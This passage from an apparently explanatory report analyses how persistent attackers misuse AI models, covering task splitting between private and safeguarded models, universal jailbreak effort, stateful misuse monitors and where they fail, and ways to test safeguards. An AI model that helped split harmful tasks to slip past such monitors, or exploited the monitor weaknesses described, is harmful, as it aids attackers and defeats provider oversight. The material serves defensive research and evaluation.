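The attackers' logs show less dramatic results. Cisco Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI. Beginners produced working tools but couldn't improve them much. One tester, whose work may have been partly legitimate, used an AI-written program to try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked.

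Anthropic comes to a different view based on 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It finds that high-risk attackers now stand out by how they organise AI systems to work together, not by technical skill. The two findings are compatible if organising AI agents well is a skill that beginners lack. They also come from very different samples.

Readers can easily credit AI with too much in these cases. One attacker with little programming knowledge used a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that this person ended up controlling nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but Cisco Talos says the person seemed to control them already. If so, the tool was all that AI could have added. In another case, an attacker had up to 582 hijacked machines mining cryptocurrency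 and used AI to manage servers, but nothing in the recovered conversations links AI to the mining software.

### What the record leaves out

A provider sees only what people do on its own service. OpenAI couldn't verify what the malware developer did with the code or tell whether the false applicants got jobs. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that within a year attackers would be running their own models, where providers couldn't see them. This has partly happened. A consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account didn't shut it down.

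Providers also report only the people they catch, and the attackers who matter most here may be the hardest to catch. Someone who does most of the work on a private model and sends a provider a few harmless-looking questions leaves almost none of the evidence that running the whole job through the provider's model would leave.

Companies then choose which of the cases they catch to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Because detection and selection can both skew the sample, published cases can show that task splitting happens, but not how common it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people misuse a model and 200 of them split their tasks. The provider catches 10% of those who ask openly and 2% of those who split, which makes 80 and 4 people. Splitters are 20% of the attackers but only about 5% of those caught.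 If the provider then publishes its ten most interesting cases and includes all four splitters, they make up 40% of the published cases.

Companies may also prefer to report cases that make their safeguards look effective or their models look powerful. But the reports also include failures. Anthropic admits that the operator of the virologists' platform returned within days of a ban.

Sources outside the AI companies have different gaps. Police reconstruct attacks that people carried out, and rarely learn about plans abandoned after an AI refused to help. Cisco Talos studied logs that hackers had exposed by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), so careful attackers are probably missing. Cisco Talos also doesn't say what share of the attackers split their tasks or how often splitting worked.

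Some of these gaps hide successful attacks, while the preference for striking cases makes AI look more useful to attackers than it usually is. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Even a complete list of attacks wouldn't settle the third claim, because it would have no control group like the one in an uplift trial.

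## Does persistence make an attacker easier to catch?

The main reply to worries about persistence is that each further request gives the provider another chance to notice the attacker. If a filter has a 1% chance of flagging each request, independently of the others, only 13% of attackers could make 200 requests without being flagged (0.99 to the power of 200). The same arithmetic applies to retries, except that here the defender needs only one success.

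Honest users also become more likely to get flagged as they make more requests. If the filter flags 0.1% of their requests, 18% of those who make 200 requests get at least one flag. An honest user who makes 2,000 requests has an 86% chance of at least one flag, about the same as an attacker who makes 200.

Attackers are also rare, so most of the people a filter flags will be honest. The table shows an invented service with a million users, a hundred of whom are attackers. Each user makes 200 requests.

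| Flags needed before the provider acts | Attackers caught | Honest users caught by mistake | Attackers among those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 18% | 1 in 2,100 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.7% | 1 in 290 |
| 3 | 32% | 0.11% | 1 in 36 |

No provider would ban 180,000 honest people to stop 87 attackers. Waiting for three flags gives a list short enough to investigate, but it omits two-thirds of the attackers.

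Real flags aren't independent either, because a filter that misses one of an attacker's requests will often miss the next for the same reason. If it flags 2% of requests from half the attackers and none from the other half, the average flag rate is still 1%, but 51% of attackers get through 200 requests without a flag.

Some attackers also need far fewer than 200 requests. The splitting attacks on the fifty biology questions in the first section made at most twelve calls to the strong model per question. If each call had a 1% chance of being flagged, an attack that used all twelve would have an 89% chance of passing without a flag.

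### What one request reveals

A filter that reads one request at a time is bad at catching harmful tasks split across several requests. Researchers often measure how well a detector works with the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

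In *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses*, Brown and colleagues compared requests derived from their refused questions with requests derived the same way from WMDP questions, which models answer freely. Llama Guard 3, a small model that flags unsafe text, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on split requests. Training it on a fifth of the examples raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76. The training and test examples came from the same attacker model, so the trained Llama Guard would probably do worse against an unfamiliar attacker.

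Better training can only go so far, because some parts of a harmful task are exactly what an honest person would ask.

### Judging requests together

Maya's relatives would keep her party secret more easily if they compared notes, because her question about Saturday evening, her request for the table and her cinema invitation look much more like detective work when considered together. *Stateful monitoring* applies this idea to AI misuse by judging each request together with earlier ones.

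The simplest way to monitor across messages is to follow a single conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents at work. On split tasks, a monitor that read only the agent's current message had an AUC of 0.90, and one that read the whole conversation so far had an AUC of 0.96. With false alarms allowed on up to 10% of harmless conversations, the first monitor caught 78% of the harmful ones and the second caught 96%.

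Judging each message on its own worked much better here than it did for Llama Guard, likely in part because an agent's actions reveal more than a user's questions. The monitor also gets another chance to detect the attack with every message.

The monitors were much worse at recognising when a conversation became harmful. Pramod and colleagues counted a first flag as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. The whole-conversation monitor's first flag was well timed in only 17% of harmful conversations, and the best monitor's in 50%. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, many by just one message, which is hardly a failure. But others came during preparation that wasn't harmful in itself. A provider that acts on those flags may stop an attack, but it will also interrupt honest people who prepare in the same way.

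A defence that follows a user across conversations has to be more selective about what it reads, because rereading the user's full history at every request would be slow and expensive. Brown and colleagues propose a defence that keeps each user's most suspicious requests, up to a limit of 30. When a new request arrives, a judging model reads this collection and decides whether to block the user.

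The defence was tested on artificial users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for each user's requests taken together. With the much smaller Llama Guard, which had the extra training, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The larger model was worse at judging single requests but much better at identifying what several had in common. An attacker who adapted to the defence could still increase its false alarms.

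*Magnet* uses a checklist instead. Experts list the components that each kind of attack requires, and a model ticks off those that appear in the answers a user has received. The system flags the user once the ticks cover a large enough share of any one attack's components. Across 336 test cases, judging each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, and 96.2% of the flags were correct. The checklist caught 75.0%, with about 95% of flags correct.

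One advantage of a checklist is that a user's innocent explanation doesn't remove a tick. But it can detect only attacks that experts have already broken down into parts, and the researchers generated only two kinds of attack, phishing and making a petrol bomb.

### Looking across a whole service

A provider can also search everyone's past requests for ones that seem to belong together. Ordinary search models look for similar topics, which often isn't enough. The robot builder's questions about batteries, motors and sensors, for example, have little in common beyond being for the same robot. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a small search model to match requests that serve the same goal. A second model then judges each new request together with the ones the search returns.

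The researchers tested this on requests that another model had reworded. A Llama 3.1 8B judge recognised 49.5% of the requests that belonged to harmful tasks when it was given one related request, and 76.5% when it was given five. When the researchers gave it five requests that they knew came from the same task, it recognised only slightly more, 77.5%. Most of the remaining misses therefore seem to come from the judge rather than the search for related requests.

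A larger judge isn't always better. With five search results, Qwen3-14B recognised 58.5% of the harmful requests, while Qwen3-8B recognised 74.1%. The larger model raised fewer false alarms but flagged too few requests.

With five search results, about 91% of the Llama judge's flags were correct, but that share depends on how common harmful requests are. If half the test requests came from harmful tasks, the judge must have flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, only about one flag in a thousand would be correct on a service where one request in 10,000 is part of a harmful task.

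Similar requests from other tasks made the search less accurate than a large volume of ordinary requests did. When Liao and colleagues hid the parts of each task among 50,000 real user requests, the top result came from the right task about 96% of the time. Adding five similar requests from other tasks for each search reduced this to 77%. Such mistakes can hurt honest users, because the system may combine their requests with a stranger's and make an innocent question look like part of a plan.

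The system in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) limits the cost of monitoring by reviewing only a few requests closely. A standard monitor scores each request, and the system groups that request with similar ones from across the service. A language model reads a group only if one request in it looks very suspicious or several look moderately suspicious. About 99% of traffic passes with almost no extra delay.

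In simulated traffic with 100 honest conversations for every attack conversation, this system caught 65.8% of attack campaigns and flagged 1.47% of honest conversations. A standard monitor with the same false alarm rate caught 55% of campaigns. With ten honest conversations per attack conversation, the system caught 81% to 87%. Real services have a far larger share of honest traffic than either simulation, and the system's advantage over standard monitoring narrows as that share grows. At a 1.47% false alarm rate, a service with a million honest conversations a day would wrongly flag 14,700 of them.

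The same study has the most direct evidence on whether persistence makes attackers easier to catch. Six testers attacked the monitor more than 100,000 times over two months. The monitor flagged their harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. This was true of ordinary jailbreaks as well as split tasks, because the testers tended to reuse variations of earlier attempts. Within a single conversation, the flag rate rose early and then levelled off. Persistence made these attackers easier to catch mainly because the monitor could connect their separate attempts.

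As Sun and colleagues found, stateful defences weaken when a provider can't tell which requests belong to the same person.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to do this without that information, using only the content of requests. One model groups requests that seem to serve the same harmful goal, and another checks that they aren't just about the same subject. On goals not in its training data, the system caught more than 76%, with a false alarm rate below 0.2%. That false alarm rate is low for a monitor of this kind, but at 0.2% per request, an honest user who makes 200 requests would still have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm.

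### Keeping records of honest users

Stateful monitoring usually requires a provider to keep records, nearly all of them from people who have done nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor a surveillance mechanism and warn that a high AUC does not prove it is ready to control real traffic.

Some businesses use AI models under an agreement that the provider keeps none of their data. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models and began keeping requests and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* attributes the change to attacks that become visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works.

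By default, Anthropic's staff can't read these records. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. If Anthropic kept the data longer, it would capture more of a project that lasts for months, but it would also store more of its customers' private work.

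Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found even 30 days difficult to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that lets the records stay in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated systems search them for signs of misuse and send any flags to the customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic employees. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in November 2026.

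This arrangement suits a bank that is worried about a stolen password or a dishonest employee. It would work less well if a company's own managers were behind the misuse, because they might be the ones who receive the flags. Its effectiveness therefore depends heavily on which customers Anthropic accepts.

OpenAI is trying to detect misuse without keeping customers' content. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for zero-retention customers assess each interaction separately, and previews a method for finding misuse across several interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal. This protects privacy but presumably makes it harder for OpenAI to check whether a signal is a false alarm.

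### Checking who is asking

Identity checks can help a provider link requests made by the same person. They can also reduce false alarms, because some honest professionals ask questions that look like an attacker's. A security tester, for example, may spend all day asking how to break into computers. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1,000 people in a month, and 600 of them are security professionals. If the provider can verify those 600 and treat them separately, it removes 60% of the false alarms without loosening the filter for anyone else.

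OpenAI began a programme of this kind in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes a later expansion that lets people request higher levels of access if they do more to prove that they work in cyber defence. According to Biometric Update, individuals must pass government ID and other identity checks, and OpenAI also considers signals such as device health. People who don't meet the requirements keep the standard level of access.

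As of November 2026, Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to approved partners and makes Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with more safeguards, generally available.

An identity check shows who someone is but not what they intend. A verified professional who turns to crime could get more dangerous help than an anonymous user, although the provider would at least know whom to investigate. The checks also disadvantage honest people who lack accepted documents, work independently or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

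### What a provider can't see

Each company sees only its own service, so *Magnet* argues for monitoring that doesn't depend on which company supplies the model. Providers could move towards this by sharing warnings about suspicious users, but that would also spread mistakes. In the invented service at the start of this section, a list of everyone with at least one flag would include 87 attackers and about 180,000 honest people. If other companies acted on the list, one false alarm could cut someone off from several services at once. Waiting for stronger evidence would protect more honest users but leave more attackers off the list.

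Sharing warnings wouldn't reveal what attackers do on private models. In the splitting attacks that Brown and colleagues studied, the provider of the strong model sees neither the original question nor the combined answer. An attacker could also retry a task thousands of times on the weak, private model without sending the provider anything.

How much a provider can see depends partly on how good the private model is. In the hacking task from the Microsoft study, Gemma-4-31B needed only three consultations, while Muse-Glimmer-30B made 27 in its longest attempt, which failed. If a filter independently flagged 1% of such requests, an attacker would avoid a flag 97% of the time with three requests and 76% of the time with 27. As private models improve, attackers are likely to need fewer of the requests that a provider can monitor, which would make them harder to detect.

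## How can a test take the persistent attacker into account?

A thief with enough time can get through any bicycle lock, so a lock is better judged by how long it holds, what tools and skill the thief needs, and whether the noise would attract attention. Tests of AI systems can similarly record the time and skill an attack requires, the money spent on accounts and computing, and the risk of exposure from each request the provider can see. A report that an expert needed seven hours, $200 and four accounts, two of which the provider banned, would tell readers much more about persistent attackers than a report that the attack succeeded.

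### Hours of expert effort

The best-known figures on attacker effort come from attempts to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the first model. Jailbreaking the second took an expert more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required developing a new method. Both jailbreaks worked about equally well, so a test that recorded only success would have rated the two models the same.

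The factor of 40 is rough, because it compares only two models and leaves out the time someone else had already spent finding the public weakness. Both tests were about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. Basic jailbreaks that anyone can find worked on some other recent models. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

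The Decoder reports that AISI later took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and comparing it with the seven hours for biology wouldn't show whether safeguards are getting better or worse.

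The time to a first success matters less than the time for a whole project. Suppose a project needs 100 answers that the model would refuse to give. If seven hours of work produces a universal jailbreak that unlocks all of them, that works out to about four minutes per answer. If every answer needs a new seven-hour jailbreak, the project takes 700 hours. A tester therefore needs to plot how many answers an attacker has obtained after each hour of effort.

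### From hours to expected harm

Even a good curve doesn't show how much harm to expect, because that also depends on how many people would keep trying. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that testers can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and each one who gets past the safeguards has a 2% chance of completing a harmful project. The table's third column gives the expected number of successes. The last column adds one organised group that will work for thousands of hours and has a 50% chance of success once it gets past the safeguards.

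| Time needed to get past safeguards | People who persist that long | Expected successes | With the group added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 900 | 18 | 18.5 |
| 7 hours | 200 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 70 hours | 20 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 700 hours | 1 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

Raising the effort required from 10 minutes to 7 hours, about 40 times as much, divides the expected successes by only 4.5, because many of these people are willing to spend an evening on it. Raising it from 70 hours to 700 divides the individuals' expected successes by 20 but reduces the total, including the group's, by less than half. The group's share of expected successes rises from just over half to 96%. A developer that makes its safeguards harder to beat may therefore stop nearly all the individuals and still face most of the risk it faced at 70 hours.

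The table's figures also hold only if everyone has to find their own way past the safeguards. If getting past them takes 70 hours, and one of the 20 people who persist that long publishes a method others can copy in ten minutes, the expected number of successes among the 1,000 rises from 0.4 to 18.

### A safety case for safeguards

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could connect measured effort to expected harm. In the example, a hypothetical developer hires a *red team*, people who attack the system on the developer's behalf, and gives them harmful requests that experts have chosen to represent a real project. Each response gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would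 give without safeguards. The result is a curve for each tester, showing requests fulfilled against time spent.

Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer only tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team sets the penalty by working out how long it takes to get a new account. If a new account takes 8 hours to get, a tester who works for 10 hours and would have been banned three times has a recorded effort of 34 hours.

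The developer then calculates the expected harm per year:

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

- a is the number of people who make a serious attempt each year.
- D is the average harm if an attempt succeeds.
- f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend.
- p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t.

The integral averages the chance of success over people with different amounts of patience, as the invented table did in four rows. The developer calculates R once for a world without the model and once for a world with the model and its safeguards. The difference is the model's uplift, measured as harm.

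The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so the project takes 20 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards for all 100 answers takes another 40 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success on day 60 instead of day 20. The reduction in risk depends on how many people give up between day 20 and day 60.

Because someone may publish a jailbreak after release, the developer keeps testing and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month. Clymer and colleagues check this promise by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold because attackers still need time to complete their projects, so a one-month response is fast enough. It would be far too slow for a harm that someone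 could cause within days, a problem they leave open.

They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It assumes, for instance, that publishing a jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, although easier access could well do so. It also counts getting caught only as lost time, which probably understates the value of reporting users to the police, because an arrest can end a project that a ban would only delay.

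The example is also limited to novices with less than $30,000, so it leaves out the organised group that dominated the invented table. That omission would be serious for a model such as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic judged could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift without safeguards. A safety case for such a model would need a separate estimate for these attackers. A survey of ordinary people's patience wouldn't help much with that estimate, because there are so few of these attackers.

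### Building the test

A tester needs several versions of the same test, usually called arms, to find out where an attacker's success comes from. The table gives invented results for 100 harmful tasks. Every arm gets the same supporting software, token budget and number of attempts, and a task counts as completed if any attempt succeeds. In the split arms, the tester divides each task according to a plan fixed in advance.

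| Arm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Strong model without safeguards, whole tasks | 60 |
| Strong model without safeguards, split tasks | 65 |
| Strong model with safeguards, whole tasks | 2 |
| Strong model with safeguards, split tasks | 30 |
| Weak model alone, split tasks | 25 |
| Weak model working with the safeguarded strong model, split tasks | 45 |

Splitting raises the safeguarded model's score by 28 tasks. Some of that gain could arise because the plan makes the tasks easier as well as more innocent-looking. But the same plan adds only five tasks when the model has no safeguards, so most of the 28 probably come from getting past refusals. A tester who ran only the safeguarded model, with and without splitting, couldn't separate these two effects.

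The weak model completes 25 tasks alone and 45 with the strong model's help, so that help adds 20. Subtracting the 2 whole tasks the strong model completes from the pair's 45 would give 43, which also counts everything the weak model could already do. Giving the weak model the same number of fresh attempts with and without help keeps the effect of retrying out of the comparison.

A capability curve, which plots score against tokens used, shows whether the strong model's 60 is close to its limit. If the model scores 30 at 1 million tokens, 55 at 10 million and 60 at 50 million, a test that stopped at 1 million would show only half of the model's score at 50 million. The pair needs its own curve because a weak model may use extra tokens badly.

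A tester can measure the value of a verifier by scoring the same attempts in two ways. The pair's score of 45 is valid only if the attacker can recognise a correct result. If the weak model has to choose one attempt per task without knowing which is right, the score might fall to 28. The higher score is the better estimate when the result is a program that the attacker can run, and the lower one is better when checking the result takes slow laboratory work.

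The tester should also count the successes during which the provider's monitor flagged the attacker. If the monitor flagged the attacker during 15 of the pair's 45 successes, the attacker completed 30 tasks unnoticed. The tester should also record how many accounts and requests each success took.

Testers can then compare people who have the weak model and the internet with people who also have the strong model. The difference in their results is the strong model's uplift to people. Comparing the second group with the automated pair shows whether human direction helps or hinders. The groups should include some experts if the main concern is a skilled team.

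This arm takes far more resources than the others. The eight-week laboratory trial would have taken almost 24,000 hours of participants' time if everyone had attended every session. It makes sense to run the automated arms first and recruit people only if the trial's result could change a decision. If the strong model adds one task to the weak model's 25, a large trial is hard to justify. If it adds 20 and the developer is considering a release with few restrictions, a trial may be justified.

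### What developers do now

Developers already use several parts of this design. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released with two levels of safeguards. In ExploitBench, one of its tests, the model tries to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. In one version of the test, the model may stop at any point, while in the other, the software tells it to keep trying if it stops before it has fully succeeded. The model made five attempts per flaw in each version, with up to 300 turns per attempt.

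The instruction to keep trying raised the average from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16 stages. The gain is modest and may not come from persistence alone. The software sends the instruction only after an incomplete attempt, so the instruction also signals to the model that it hasn't finished. A real attacker would also need some way to know that an attempt was incomplete.

Anthropic reports results on another cyber benchmark with time limits of two and six hours, which gives two points on a capability curve. On a third test, involving the Firefox browser, the model succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. More attempts or tokens could barely raise a score that high, so measuring the value of persistence would require harder tasks.

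These cyber tests ran without safeguards. When Anthropic tested the safeguarded version, Fable 5.1, its filters consistently detected the cyber tasks and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion is convincing for tasks like the ones tested, which openly involve attacking software, but less convincing for an attack split into harmless-looking parts that might not trigger the filters. Fable 5.1 is also allowed to look for flaws in source code, which is ordinary defensive work but can be the first step of an attack.

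OpenAI tests some situations in which no single request reveals the danger. It says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the risk comes from the broader context. In its system card, OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better over long interactions and refuses more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk. These tests are closer to a persistent attack than single questions are, but someone who splits a task across separate accounts may leave the model no broader context to notice.

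A developer can also respond to splitting by blocking more requests. Anthropic first released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, partly because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Such broad blocking makes splitting much harder, but honest biologists lose the model's help.

In one human test of Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates spent 16 hours working with experts in using AI on plans to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three didn't. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the model. But because every team used AI, the exercise mostly compares specialists with generalists who had the same help, and doesn't measure how much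 the model added.

Anthropic also asked experts to explore harmful scenarios with the model and rate its uplift from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. This spread suggests that the result depends heavily on the person, the scenario or both. Across these exercises, users who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught more of its mistakes, while others kept working from them.

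Anthropic sometimes omits uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. But a model that looks unremarkable when tested alone could still work unusually well with a particular weak model, so a quick test of the pair would be useful before skipping the trial.

Developers prepare for stronger attacks after release in several ways. Anthropic finds it hard to say with confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, so it applies the protections meant for a model that can. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests giving red teams advantages that real attackers lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for the extra effort a real attacker might put in. OpenAI repeats jailbreaks from earlier tests on each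 new model and searches for new ones.

Forkast reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and committed to continue after release. This figure measures OpenAI's search effort, but not how long an attacker would need to find a jailbreak. A developer could report both by recording how much searching came before each discovery.

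### How large a budget is enough?

The full design is expensive. A set of cyber tasks that costs $3,550 to run in one arm costs $21,300 to run in all six. A large company can easily afford this, but an academic group may not be able to. Experts also have to write the split versions of the tasks and check that the parts look harmless.

AISI is trying to reduce the cost by defining *minimum informative budgets*, the smallest budgets at which a low score reflects the model's limits rather than an early cut-off. It checks whether a model's *reach*, the range of tasks it can solve, has stopped growing as the budget rises. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within reach only if the model solved it in at least two separate runs, so one lucky success wouldn't count.

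They also used a simple rule to decide when a curve has flattened, which compares the score at the full budget B with the score at half of it:

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here y is the score, and g estimates how many points a tenfold increase in budget would add at the current rate. They treated a g below one point as weak growth. If a model scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 61.2% with 50 million, g is about 4 and the test should probably continue. If the score rises only from 61.0% to 61.2% over the same doubling, g is about 0.7 and the tester might stop.

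A curve can flatten even when the model has not reached the limit of its ability. The curves for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview flattened on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. McFadyen and colleagues think that Sonnet had reached its limit, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. A curve can also flatten because a test has no tasks of medium length. If half the tasks need 1 million tokens and the rest need 100 million, the score will barely change between 5 million and 50 million tokens, however capable the model is. Test sets should therefore include tasks of many lengths.

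The minimum budget also depends on the supporting software. In one experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, an improved version reached a 25% success rate on cyber tasks with about 13% of the tokens the ordinary version needed. The improvements took two weeks of concentrated work. A persistent attacker could make similar ones after release, so a result that needed a large budget during testing may later need only a small one.

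Testers could further reduce the testing they need by predicting the results of large runs from smaller ones, and AISI is developing methods for this. Forecasts beyond the number of attempts tested need assumptions about the hardest tasks, so Singh and Singh recommend reporting three things separately: what the test measured, the range of results compatible with that measurement, and the forecast that follows from a particular assumption. A tester could check the forecast by running a random tenth of the tasks at the full budget. Reusing an older model's results is riskier, because AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

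None of these methods predicts how long safeguards will last. A red team that finds nothing for 50 hours may find a universal jailbreak in the next hour. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous testing partly for this reason.

### When every system looks dangerous

If testers allow unlimited effort, almost every system fails. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and enough retries will succeed at any task that isn't impossible. A rule that required safeguards to resist all attacks would probably block every useful model, including those that add very little risk.

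Testers can account for persistent attackers by deciding in advance which attackers matter and how much time and money each could spend. They might consider a novice with 200 hours and $2,000, and a skilled team with 5,000 hours and $1 million, then report separately what each could achieve. McFadyen and colleagues similarly note that results at small computing budgets are informative about attackers with few resources, and results at large budgets about those with many.

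Anthropic's biological and chemical thresholds distinguish attackers by skill. One covers people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, and the other well-resourced teams that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist. Neither definition includes how long the attacker would persist. Adding a length of time and a budget would make it easier to tell whether testers had put in enough effort.

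Testers also have to compare the results with what these attackers could do without the model. Suppose the organised group in the invented table has a 40% chance of success without the model and a 50% chance with it. When the safeguards take 700 hours to beat, the expected number of successes is 0.52, but the group would account for 0.4 even without the model. If the individuals couldn't succeed without it, the model's uplift is 0.12, less than a quarter of the total.

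Most of that uplift, 0.1 out of 0.12, still comes from the group. If a success by the group would also do 100 times as much harm as a success by an individual, the group accounts for 99.8% of the added harm. Making the safeguards even harder for individuals to beat would then barely reduce the harm, and the developer would do better to concentrate on the group.
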